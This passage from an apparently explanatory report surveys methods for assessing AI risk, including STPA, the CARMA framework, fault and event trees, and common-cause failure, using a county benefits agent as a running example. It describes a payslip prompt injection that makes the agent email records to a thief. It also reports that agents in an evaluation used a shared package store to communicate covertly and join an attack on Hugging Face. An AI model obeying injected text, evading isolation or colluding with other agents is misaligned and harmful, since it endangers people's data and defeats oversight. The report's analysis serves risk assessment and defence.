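| Letter writer | Uses an old address | Claimant misses a deadline and loses the benefit | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| Document reader | Takes a monthly wage for a weekly one | Agent refuses an eligible claimant | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Rule checker | Applies last year's income limit | Agent refuses some eligible claimants | 6 | 2 | 6 | 72 |
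| Payment link | Goes down | Rent money arrives a day late | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The products are a rough guide at best. A failure that kills people (10) but is rare (2) and easy to spot (2) scores 40, while a moderate nuisance rated 4 on every scale scores 64. A more serious difficulty for AI is that the language model inside the agent is a single component that can fail in an enormous number of ways.

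A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, examines flows instead of components. For each flow, the team works through a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late", "reverse" and "as well as". For the documents that reach the county's agent, "more" might mean a factory closure that brings in 5,000 claims in a week. "As well as" might mean a payslip that lists wages but also contains hidden text instructing the agent to approve the claim. The guide words make the team consider deviations that nobody would have raised unprompted.

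### Searching for unsafe decisions

Both procedures look for departures from the design. But an eligible claimant can lose her home while the county's system works as its designers intended. Suppose she is in hospital when the agent writes to ask for a recent payslip, and it suspends payment when she doesn't reply within two weeks. The letter went to the right address and the agent counted the days correctly, so an FMEA team would have no failed component to enter in its table.

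System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, is better suited to this kind of hazard. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a family losing its home or the county paying people who don't qualify. It then draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information each controller receives in return. In the county, managers set the agent's targets, the agent controls payments, and caseworkers can overrule the agent. For every control action, the team asks four questions about how it could be unsafe, answered here for "suspend payment".

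| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when it should | It goes on paying a claimant who has died |
| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | It suspends a claimant who is in hospital |
| The agent takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It suspends a claimant before the deadline in its own letter |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | It keeps a suspension in place after the payslip arrives |

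In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. The agent suspends the patient because it treats silence as a sign that she no longer qualifies, and because it has no way to learn that she is ill. The county might therefore have a caseworker phone her before any suspension. The team also asks why people might fail to act safely. If the agent refuses 300 claims a day, three caseworkers on eight-hour shifts have less than five minutes for each, so they will often fail to overrule the agent.

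An STPA team could easily overlook the misread wage, which the FMEA team found by going down its list of components. The STPA team would find it only in the last step, and only if somebody asked why the agent might treat a claimant as earning too much. STPA also depends on the diagram. If the team leaves out the neighbouring counties whose agents use the same income database, it will not ask what those agents could do to the database. The procedure produces no scores or probabilities, so the team still has to sort a long list of unsafe actions.

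### The CARMA framework

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) wanted a procedure for general-purpose models, which have no fixed design or task to search for hazards. They chose breadth over depth. Their framework divides everything relevant about a system into four categories.

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reasoning, planning or using tools.
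- Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity.
- Affordances are the access and conditions that let the system act, such as permissions, speed and security.
- Impact domains are where harm occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere.

These categories contain ten groups and about 60 narrower "aspects", with example hazards below them. Assessors take one item at a time, hold the others fixed, and imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system. For example, they might ask what new harm would become possible if the county's agent could issue payments of any size without approval.

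Analysts also look for hazards from both incompetence, such as misreading a wage, and competence, which causes harm when the system succeeds at something its owners would not want. For example, if managers tell the agent to cut overpayments, it may discover that asking for more documents works very well because many eligible people give up. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and they regard mixtures of the two as an important source of new risks.

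Assessors connect these hazards to harms by reasoning in both directions. Working forwards, they might start from the agent's ability to read uploaded files and arrive at a forged document that redirects someone's rent to a thief. Working backwards, they might start from an eviction and ask what must have happened first: the agent had the authority to stop payments, the payments stopped, and nobody reversed the decision in time. A list of 26 "propagation operators", or ways in which harm spreads and grows, helps them extend these chains of events. One is correlation, in which many copies of a system make the same mistake.

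Assessors then give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8 for a stated period. The severity scale covers deaths, financial losses, unemployment, environmental damage and other harms.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
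| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

California's limits of 50 deaths or $1 billion both fall in level 2. The scale is not quite consistent, because one death corresponds to $10 million at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 but to $1 million at level 4. As a result, a loss of $50 billion ranks above 5,000 deaths.

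The likelihood scale has a more serious fault, a gap between its two lowest levels. Level 8 covers probabilities above one in ten, and each level below it covers a range ten times smaller, down to level 1, which ends at one in 100 million. Level 0 covers only probabilities below one in a trillion. A standard table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. For an event that kills 500 million people, likelihood level 1 gives a risk level of 6 and likelihood level 0 gives 0, so a chance of one in a billion could receive either. Some of the examples meant to guide assessors are also misplaced. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is one in 46,656, but the scale lists it between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

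The results go into a report card. For each of the ten groups, it shows the highest risk level of any scenario, with separate columns for hazards on their own, for interactions, and for versions of each that use the propagation operators. It also shows the highest level overall and a chart of six broad dangers, such as infrastructure failure and governance breakdown. Taking the maximum keeps the worst scenario visible, but a group with 20 scenarios at level 5 gets the same entry as a group with one. A separate grid shows how many scenarios fall in each cell, and a log records the reasoning. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework uses the highest estimate, so the card is cautious by design.

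Wisakanto and colleagues report little testing. Experts from other high-risk industries reviewed drafts, praised the two-way reasoning and the documentation, and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. The spreadsheet that implements the framework was an alpha version undergoing its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues had planned, but not completed, full case studies and research on how many hazards assessors find and whether different assessors agree. Their own comparison of assessment methods rates probabilistic risk assessment "high" for coverage of threats to society and "low" for enforcing objectivity.

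### How hazards combine

The listed hazards can affect one another. Sometimes one hazard triggers another. For example, a fault in the document reader causes 2,000 wrongful refusals in a week, which cause a backlog of appeals. A hazard can also make another more likely without directly causing it. The backlog, for instance, leads caseworkers to check each refusal less carefully, so they confirm more of the wrongful ones.

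Other features cause harm only in combination. Suppose the agent marks each claim as incomplete until a caseworker has checked the claimant's identity, and the caseworkers' screen hides incomplete claims to save them time. Each rule would be sensible alone, but together they would hide every unchecked claim from the caseworkers, so nobody would ever check it.

Systems that share a resource can also create a hazard together. If 50 counties' agents query the same income database, and each repeats its query whenever the response is slow, a short delay can grow into an outage even though no agent has sent an unreasonable number of queries.

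The team records what it finds in an interaction table. Each cell in this one shows how the hazard on the left affects the hazard at the top.

| | Wrongful refusals | Appeals backlog | Careless review | Database outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | – | Trigger it | None found | None found |
| Appeals backlog | None found | – | Makes it likelier | None found |
| Careless review | Makes them likelier | None found | – | None found |
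| Database outage | Makes them likelier, because the agent relies on payslips alone | None found | None found | – |

The table shows a loop in which wrongful refusals create a backlog, the backlog makes reviews careless, and careless reviews let more wrongful refusals stand. A list of four separate entries would not have shown this loop. Putting numbers in the cells requires methods for dependent events, such as Bayesian networks.

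CARMA's version of the table covers pairs of aspects. Assessors ask whether each pair creates a new route to harm, amplifies a known risk or changes its character, and they write up every interaction as a new scenario. The work grows quickly, because n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Items | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hazards in the county's table | 6 | 4 |
| 10 CARMA groups | 45 | 120 |
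| 60 CARMA aspects | 1,770 | 34,220 |
| 777 risks in the first MIT repository | 301,476 | About 78 million |

One person spending ten minutes on each combination would need about seven working weeks to examine the pairs of aspects and nearly three years to examine the triples. Yet some hazards appear only in triples. The county's agent reads files from strangers, can open every claimant's record and can send email. A payslip with hidden instructions could make it email other people's records to a thief. This attack fails if any one of the three features is missing, so a team could examine all three pairs and find nothing wrong. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known and imagined threats instead of examining every combination.

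Another shortcut is to examine only hazards that share a person, a data source or a tool. It works if the team knows what the parts of the system share.

### Evidence from groups of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. An interaction table would have helped only if somebody had thought of the package store as a means of communication. METR says it had to leave much of the analysis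 to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the broad account.

One incident can't show how much of the danger comes from putting agents in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. The task was deliberately impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the budget. Each arrangement ran about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

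With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two. On another task, involving a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An analyst therefore can't estimate a team's score by subtracting a standard amount from the model's single-agent score.

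Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage, although the link was much weaker for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so the results show that teams can be much less safe than single agents, but not how often this happens.

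The agents in those teams shared one goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people and compete for something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. In each scenario they compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent.

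On average, teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the computing scenarios, teams using Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible total when the agents could exchange messages and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the food and travel scenarios, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before reading it.

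The remedies differed between settings. Stopping an agent from placing an order while it had unread messages turned 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. The size of the hazard from acting in a group therefore depends on the rules the agents work under, and an assessment has to specify them. The study measures lost work and missed appointments, which are far less severe than catastrophes.

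*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates that even agents that behave identically can cause trouble. In its experiment, groups of nine agents had to divide their requests for a resource. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and in others each saw a different one. With one model, Sol, the total number of requests was almost the same in both conditions (160 and 158 out of 216), but none of the groups with a common number completed all eight possible jobs, while nine of the groups with different numbers did. A test of how often an agent requests the resource would have shown almost no difference between the conditions. The effect also appeared in Gemini but not in Haiku, whose agents made the same choice in every condition.

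### Knowing when to stop

No procedure can establish that a team's list of hazards is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm. They leave assessors to judge when they have searched enough, and ask them to record their reasons. Published work is also little help in checking the list. Touzet and colleagues find that public risk scenarios for AI tend to concentrate on one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

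A team can at least look for signs that its list is too short. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many defects they have missed by having two groups search independently, and the county could do the same with hazards. Suppose one group finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's hazards, so if it also found half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total (40 × 30 ÷ 20), of which the two groups have found 50. But this assumes that the groups search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two groups with the same training will tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. For example, if neither group thinks of a package store as a way to send messages, their agreement on other hazards is no evidence that agents can't communicate.

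Leaving out a hazard can only lower the estimated total risk, so totals based on incomplete lists tend to be lower bounds. Adding a leak term, which accounts for unlisted causes, can make up some of the shortfall. A total can still be too high if the team has overestimated the hazards it did list.

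## Writing a hazard as a sequence of events

An entry in a hazard list has no probability of its own because it can lead to different outcomes. For example, the county's agent reads files from strangers, which might lead to a theft of data or to nothing at all. An analyst can estimate the chance of a theft only after writing down what would have to happen first. Engineers do this with fault trees, which work back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and event trees, which work forward from a first event to its possible outcomes.

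### Fault trees

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to 1961, when engineers used it to study a missile launch control system. The analyst begins with the unwanted outcome, or top event, and asks what could cause it directly. The analyst joins the causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough, and then breaks down each cause in the same way until every branch ends in an event simple enough to estimate.

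For the payslip with hidden instructions, the county's tree might look like this. The probabilities are invented and apply to one malicious payslip.

- Top event: the agent emails other people's records to a thief. All three of these must happen (AND):
  - The upload scanner misses the hidden text (0.20).
  - The agent obeys the text (0.10).
  - The email filter lets the message out. Either of these is enough (OR):
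    - The filter has stopped working and nobody has noticed (0.02).
    - The filter is working but misses the message (0.08).

For an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of each cause not occurring and subtracts the product from 1. The filter therefore fails with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.92), or about 0.098. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events themselves, so the payslip succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.098, or about one in 500.

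Adding the probabilities at an OR gate is a quick approximation that works when they are small but not when they are large. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) has a teaching example in which a drone hits a person if its rotor is damaged (0.7), it miscalculates (0.2) or it loses messages (0.5). The sum is 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. If the causes are independent, the correct figure is 0.88.

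The 0.02 probability of a dead filter depends on how often staff test it. Jahanian gives a formula for equipment that fails silently at an average rate λ and that staff test every τ. If repairs are quick, the equipment is not working for a fraction 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) of the time. A filter that fails once every two years on average is dead about 2% of the time with monthly tests and 21% with yearly ones. Changing from monthly to yearly tests would raise the payslip's chance of success from one in 500 to about one in 180.

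Even without numbers, a tree is useful because it shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The county's tree has two, and both include the agent obeying the text, so neither could occur if the agent never obeyed such text. In Jahanian's main example, an industrial safety system has seven cut sets. One of them, the simultaneous failure of its two valves, accounts for about 95% of the probability that the system is out of action, so better sensors would barely reduce that probability.

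When a tree is written in words, its AND and OR conditions need careful grouping. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, in which AI generates convincing fakes AND human reviewers miss them OR targeted messages reach persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithm amplifies the content. This could mean that the fakes are necessary, together with at least one of the other three events, or that amplification is enough without any fakes. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the four events in order, the first reading gives 0.33 and the second 0.62.

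An OR gate is also wrong when an attacker can try only one route. Murray and colleagues use a separate CHOICE gate for such cases. For example, a thief might smuggle data out through a covert network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but be unable to risk both. If the routes have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, an OR gate gives 0.44, but a thief limited to one route has at most a 0.3 chance of success.

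### Event trees

An event tree branches at each step according to whether the step succeeds. Touzet and colleagues give an example that starts when a company releases a model that can write convincing phishing messages, without sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. Analysts often use an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to estimate the chance that each safeguard fails.

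Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year on hospital networks. They get in with a probability of 0.3, then take over an administrator's account with a probability of 0.2, and then encrypt the patient records before staff can stop them with a probability of 0.1. With an AI model's help, they make 400 attempts, and the probabilities rise to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15.

| How the attempt ends | Yearly number without AI | Yearly number with AI |
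|---|---|---|
| Criminals never get in | 140 | 240 |
| They get in but don't take over an account | 48 | 112 |
| They take over an account but staff stop them | 10.8 | 40.8 |
| They encrypt the records | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| All attempts | 200 | 400 |

AI doubles the number of attempts from 200 to 400 and triples each attempt's chance of success from 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.018. The number of successful attacks therefore rises sixfold, from 1.2 to 7.2. Of the six extra successes, the additional attempts alone would cause 1.2 and the higher chance of success alone would cause 2.4. The other 2.4 occur only when both changes happen together, so an analyst can't attribute them to either one alone.

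Murray and colleagues also split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI can lead new people to commit crimes as well as help existing criminals work faster. The increase from 200 to 400 attempts might be a change from 20 groups making 10 each to 25 groups making 16 each. Vetting customers might reduce the number of groups, while limiting each account's use might reduce the attempts per group.

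A limit may apply to the chance of at least one success in the year instead of the average number of successes. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an average of m successes gives a probability of 1 − e^(−m), which is 70% without AI (m = 1.2) and 99.9% with it (m = 7.2). The frequency is six times as high with AI, but the probability is only 1.4 times as high because it can't exceed 100%. For rare events the two measures nearly agree. Averages of 0.012 and 0.072 a year give probabilities of 1.2% and 6.9%. If successes aren't independent, the probability can be much lower. For example, if every success comes from a flaw that lets criminals into six hospitals at once, an average of 1.2 successes a year means 0.2 such campaigns a year, and the chance of at least one is only 18%.

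### Conditional probabilities

The 0.2 in the hospital tree must be the probability that a criminal who has already got in takes over an account. These criminals are not typical of everyone who tries. Suppose experts make a fifth of the attempts. They get in 90% of the time and, once inside, can take over an account 80% of the time. Novices get in 15% of the time and, once inside, can take over an account 5% of the time. Overall, 30% of attempts to get in succeed. If researchers placed all the attackers inside a network in a test, 20% would take over an account.

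Multiplying the two figures gives 6%, which is too low. Because most of the criminals who get in are experts, half of those who get in will take over an account, and the true figure is 15%. With the probability of the last step still at 0.1, the hospitals should expect three successful attacks a year instead of 1.2. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and Murray and colleagues ask experts for estimates in this form. An analyst who takes each step's probability from a separate test of an AI model can easily make the same mistake. The mistake can also overestimate the risk, for example when a noisy break-in alerts the staff and makes the next step harder.

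### Where trees stop working

The county's hazards contain loops, which fault trees generally do not. Wrongful refusals create a backlog, and the backlog leads to more wrongful refusals. If every 100 wrongful refusals lead to 80 more, an initial 100 eventually result in 500 in total, but an analyst who drew only one round of the loop would count 180.

Treating an attacker's attempts as identical and independent underestimates the risk, because attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues make this point in a footnote about a phishing detector, where criminals use their first 100 failures to design the next attempt. If each of 200 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18%. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 50 failures, the chance of at least one success is 53%.

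Attackers also change route when a safeguard blocks them. Suppose all criminals break into hospital systems by fraudulent email, which works with a probability of 0.3, until a new filter cuts this to 0.05. An event tree with fixed probabilities predicts one sixth as many break-ins. But if the criminals switch to unpatched software flaws, which work with a probability of 0.2, the number falls by only a third. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore replaces fixed probabilities with an attacker's choices in a game. The defender picks safeguards first, knowing which types of attacker exist but not which type will come, and tries to limit the damage from the worst response. The most extreme losses depend on attackers who want to cause harm, so an analyst who assumes that every attacker weighs cost against profit will miss those losses.

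Some harms build up without any event to put at the top of a tree. Eligible people might gradually stop applying for housing benefit because they expect the agent to refuse them. An analyst could define the harm as a 10% fall in applications, but the probability would depend heavily on the threshold chosen. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

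AI systems can also find routes that are missing from the tree. Murray and colleagues concede that their choice of scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack. In December 2025 they thought this might be justified for the following 12 months, because new combinations, such as an AI agent as the attacker, were probably a fairly small part of the risk. Seven months later, about 700 agents in OpenAI's evaluation joined the attack on Hugging Face. One incident isn't enough to estimate such attacks' share of the risk, but a tree based on past human attacks would have had no branch for this one.

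### Alternatives and what they cost

Several other methods can represent change, reaction or choice, but they all need more numbers than a tree does. The counts below are for invented versions of the hospital example.

| Method | What it adds | Numbers the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | Nothing; one sequence in one period | 4 (attempts and three steps) |
| Time-indexed model | Values that change each month | 48 for a year; 92 if they also depend on whether an attack succeeded the month before |
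| Markov model | Setbacks, repairs and repeated attempts | Up to 12 for a network with four possible states |
| Agent-based simulation | Attackers and hospitals that react to each other | 25 for five kinds of participant with five rules each |
| Influence diagram | Decisions and their effects | 16 if two yes-or-no decisions affect every number |

A Markov model lists the states a system can be in and the chance of moving from each state to every other. It suits a race between attackers and defenders. Suppose intruders need ten days on average to take over an account, staff need five to evict them, and each side's chance of succeeding in the next hour stays constant. The intruders then win one race in three. If AI doubles their speed, they win half. These models grow quickly as systems get larger. Ten computers that can each be clean or compromised have 1,024 joint states and more than a million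 possible transitions. Murray and colleagues note that analysts can rarely observe the values such models need.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) criticises standard methods of measuring cyber risk as "snapshot models of risk". A later paper, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), treats software flaws as a queue awaiting repair, with each flaw attracting a growing number of attackers until someone patches it. A simplified version shows why timing matters. A flaw starts with one attacker, and defenders have a 10% chance of patching it each day. If the number of attackers grows by 5% a day, the flaw accumulates about 18 attacker-days on average before the patch. At 10% growth the average is 100, and at 12% it is infinite. The number of attackers can't grow forever in reality, but a small change in growth can still matter far more than a tree with fixed probabilities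 would suggest. In the full model, defenders must use AI to get better at both finding and patching flaws to stay ahead.

Agent-based simulation gives each simulated criminal and hospital rules for responding to the others, so it can represent adaptation directly. However, the rules for how criminals respond to a new defence would mostly be guesses. Influence diagrams are more useful when someone has to choose between safeguards. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combined influence diagrams with fault trees, so that some events depended on outside factors and others on decisions the model was meant to inform.

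Jackson and colleagues describe keeping a static model and updating or replacing it often, which takes less effort than building a dynamic one. Participants in their workshop worried that the few organisations doing this work would struggle to keep up. Even so, for most one-year assessments, frequent revision is probably a better use of time than a dynamic model full of guesses. The main exception is a risk that depends on whether attackers or defenders move faster.

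### How finely to split a scenario

Murray and colleagues combined the kinds of attacker, target and method in their cyber example to get 560 possible scenarios, but could model only a few in detail. For each scenario they modelled, they had to decide how many steps to estimate separately.

There are three arguments for splitting a hazard into narrow steps. First, an expert can judge a narrow step more easily than a broad one that mixes many considerations. Second, a detailed risk model shows which step limits the attackers, and therefore where a safeguard would help most. Third, tests of AI models usually measure narrow abilities, which match narrow steps better than broad ones.

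But splitting can leave out routes that an expert would have considered without listing them. If incident records show that 30% of attempts get into a hospital's network, that figure covers every way in. An analyst who replaces it with estimates for fraudulent email (0.2) and software flaws (0.1) gets 0.28, which leaves out stolen passwords and bribed employees. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined figure may not describe any possible attack. Small errors also compound when estimates are multiplied. If every estimate is 20% too high, the product of three steps is 1.7 times the correct value and the product of ten is 6.2 times the correct value.

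Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. They worried that detail gives a false sense of accuracy and makes results too sensitive to weak assumptions, and some preferred to estimate only to the nearest power of ten. Murray and colleagues partly accept this objection. They stop splitting a step into smaller ones once an expert can estimate it and it captures each way AI might help. They also keep a step whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

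The right level of detail depends partly on the decision. An official who wants to know whether the total risk exceeds a limit may need only a few broad steps, whereas a developer choosing between two safeguards needs to see the steps those safeguards affect. An analyst with enough time can estimate the same step both as a whole and with a detailed tree. If breach records give a probability of 0.3 for the whole step and the tree gives 0.1, the tree probably omits a route or contains a badly wrong estimate.

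### Shared vocabularies

If two teams use different words for the same event, their trees can be impossible to compare even when both are sound. The teams could take shared terms from an ontology, which in computing is a formal list of concepts and their relations that software can read. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which has 56 classes of concept and 61 types of relation. Its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, has 402 classes, including 118 purposes for AI systems and 44 sources of risk.

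AIRO links a risk source to a risk, the risk to its direct consequence, and the consequence to its impact on people, society or the environment. A control can act at any of these points. In the county's case, the hidden text is a risk source, the email to the thief is a consequence, and a claimant's loss from identity fraud is an impact. Golpayegani and colleagues separate consequences from impacts because international risk standards focus on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act focuses on people's health, safety and rights.

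One example in the paper is an invented system that watches students for cheating in online exams. Its record lists the students as the people affected, inaccuracy for students with darker skin as a risk, and bias testing as a control. With thousands of such records, an official could search for every education system that has this risk but no bias testing. However, the printed record contains no probability. AIRO has terms for likelihood and frequency, but its core concepts don't include AND and OR gates or conditional probabilities, so an official could not reconstruct a fault tree from them.

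*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) proposes a way to close this gap for attack trees, which resemble fault trees but have an attacker's goal at the top. Analysts would store their models in a standard web data format, linked to a shared ontology of risk. Software could then analyse the same data in different ways, including with fault trees and Bayesian networks.

A more basic limitation for regulators of frontier AI is that Golpayegani and colleagues designed AIRO for AI systems, such as the exam monitor, and left out the separate risk process that the Act requires for general-purpose models. They tested it on only three cases, but 22 of 63 studies citing the original AIRO paper reused the ontology, and IBM's researchers built it into a risk-management tool.

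### What a regulator would need to standardise

A regulator could leave developers to estimate their own probabilities and still require a common format. To compare two trees, an official would need at least the following in the same form:

- the first event, the final harm, and the period and unit of measurement
- the types of attacker, target and method
- the wording of each step, including which earlier steps have already succeeded
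- the meaning of each gate, and whether the model has a leak term for missing causes
- a machine-readable file that links each number to its evidence.

Gates need exact definitions because even careful analysts may define them differently or make mistakes. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, so their totals exclude routes that another team might allow for. As printed, their general formula for an AND gate gives a probability of 1 when none of the required steps has happened, although their formula for a complete attack path is correct.

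Nuclear regulators have gone further and built standard models of their own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a model for each plant, using a standard method for drawing event trees and standard data on first events, equipment and human performance. Analysts can adjust the data for a particular plant. The fault trees are less detailed than those in the operators' own assessments. NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* traces the programme to two sets of simplified event trees from the early 1980s. Spain's nuclear regulator has a similar project. *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, by Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues, explains that reviewers struggle to keep track of all the assumptions in an operator's model, and that building a model themselves gives them a more independent view.

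An AI regulator could not yet copy this arrangement in full. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or influence diagrams best suit each class of AI risk, and models of the same scenario built in different ways are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, analysts can take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods based on real incidents. They have no equivalent for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, so a regulator would have to define the steps before it could standardise how to write them down.

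## Representing dependence between events

The county's fault tree put the chance of a malicious payslip getting past the upload scanner, the agent and the email filter at 1 in 500, by multiplying the probabilities that each fails. This assumes the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of the others. But if the scanner and the filter run on the same server, a single outage disables both. The independence assumption can affect the result more than any of the individual probabilities, and with three fairly good safeguards it can change the result by a factor of 10,000.

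Analysts use the words "dependence" and "correlation" loosely for three different things.

| Term | What is linked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between events | Outcomes within one attempt | Most criminals who get into a hospital's network are experts, so they are likelier than the average attacker to take over an account |
| Common-cause failure | Safeguards that fail for one shared reason | A server outage disables both the scanner and the filter |
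| Correlation between uncertain parameters | An analyst's possible errors about several rates | If an AI model is better at writing malware than the analyst thinks, it is probably also better at avoiding detection |

Common-cause failure is a kind of dependence between events. Engineers give it its own name because a single cause can disable both a system and its backups. Correlation between parameters comes from the analyst's lack of knowledge. It would vanish if somebody measured the true rates, but a server shared by the system and its backups could still fail and disable them all.

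### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests: it trains the model to refuse them, filters what users ask, and filters what the model answers. Each safeguard fails on one dangerous request in 100. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail on the same request with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

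Engineers often correct this figure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a shared cause that disables all the safeguards at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability p, all three fail together with probability βp + ((1 − β)p)³. When β is 5% and p is 1%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, and the second is too small to matter.

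| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 500 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If the safeguards failed independently, adding a fourth of the same quality would cut the probability that all of them fail to one in 100 million. With β at 5%, that probability would stay at about one in 2,000, because the shared cause would disable the fourth safeguard too. The developer would do better to look for the shared cause, which might be a faulty update that reaches every filter or a gap in the examples it used to train all three.

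The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every safeguard or none. More detailed versions use separate fractions for causes that disable two safeguards and causes that disable three. Estimating β is a greater difficulty. Nuclear engineers can use records of equipment failures at many plants, but AI developers have no comparable records for their safeguards.

An analyst who knows nothing about dependence can still report Fréchet bounds, the lowest and highest joint probabilities that any form of dependence allows. Three safeguards can't all fail more often than the most reliable of them fails, so the upper bound is the smallest of the individual probabilities. The lower bound is the sum of the three probabilities minus two, or zero if that is negative. Here the probability lies between 0 and 1 in 100. Zero is possible because the safeguards might miss different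 requests, so that at least one always works. For the county's payslip, the upper bound is 0.098, so the probability given earlier as one in 500 could be almost one in ten.

Even limited testing can narrow these bounds. If tests show that the two filters fail together on at most one dangerous request in 1,000, the three safeguards can't all fail together more often than that, no matter how the model's own refusals relate to the filters' failures.

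### Estimates that are wrong together

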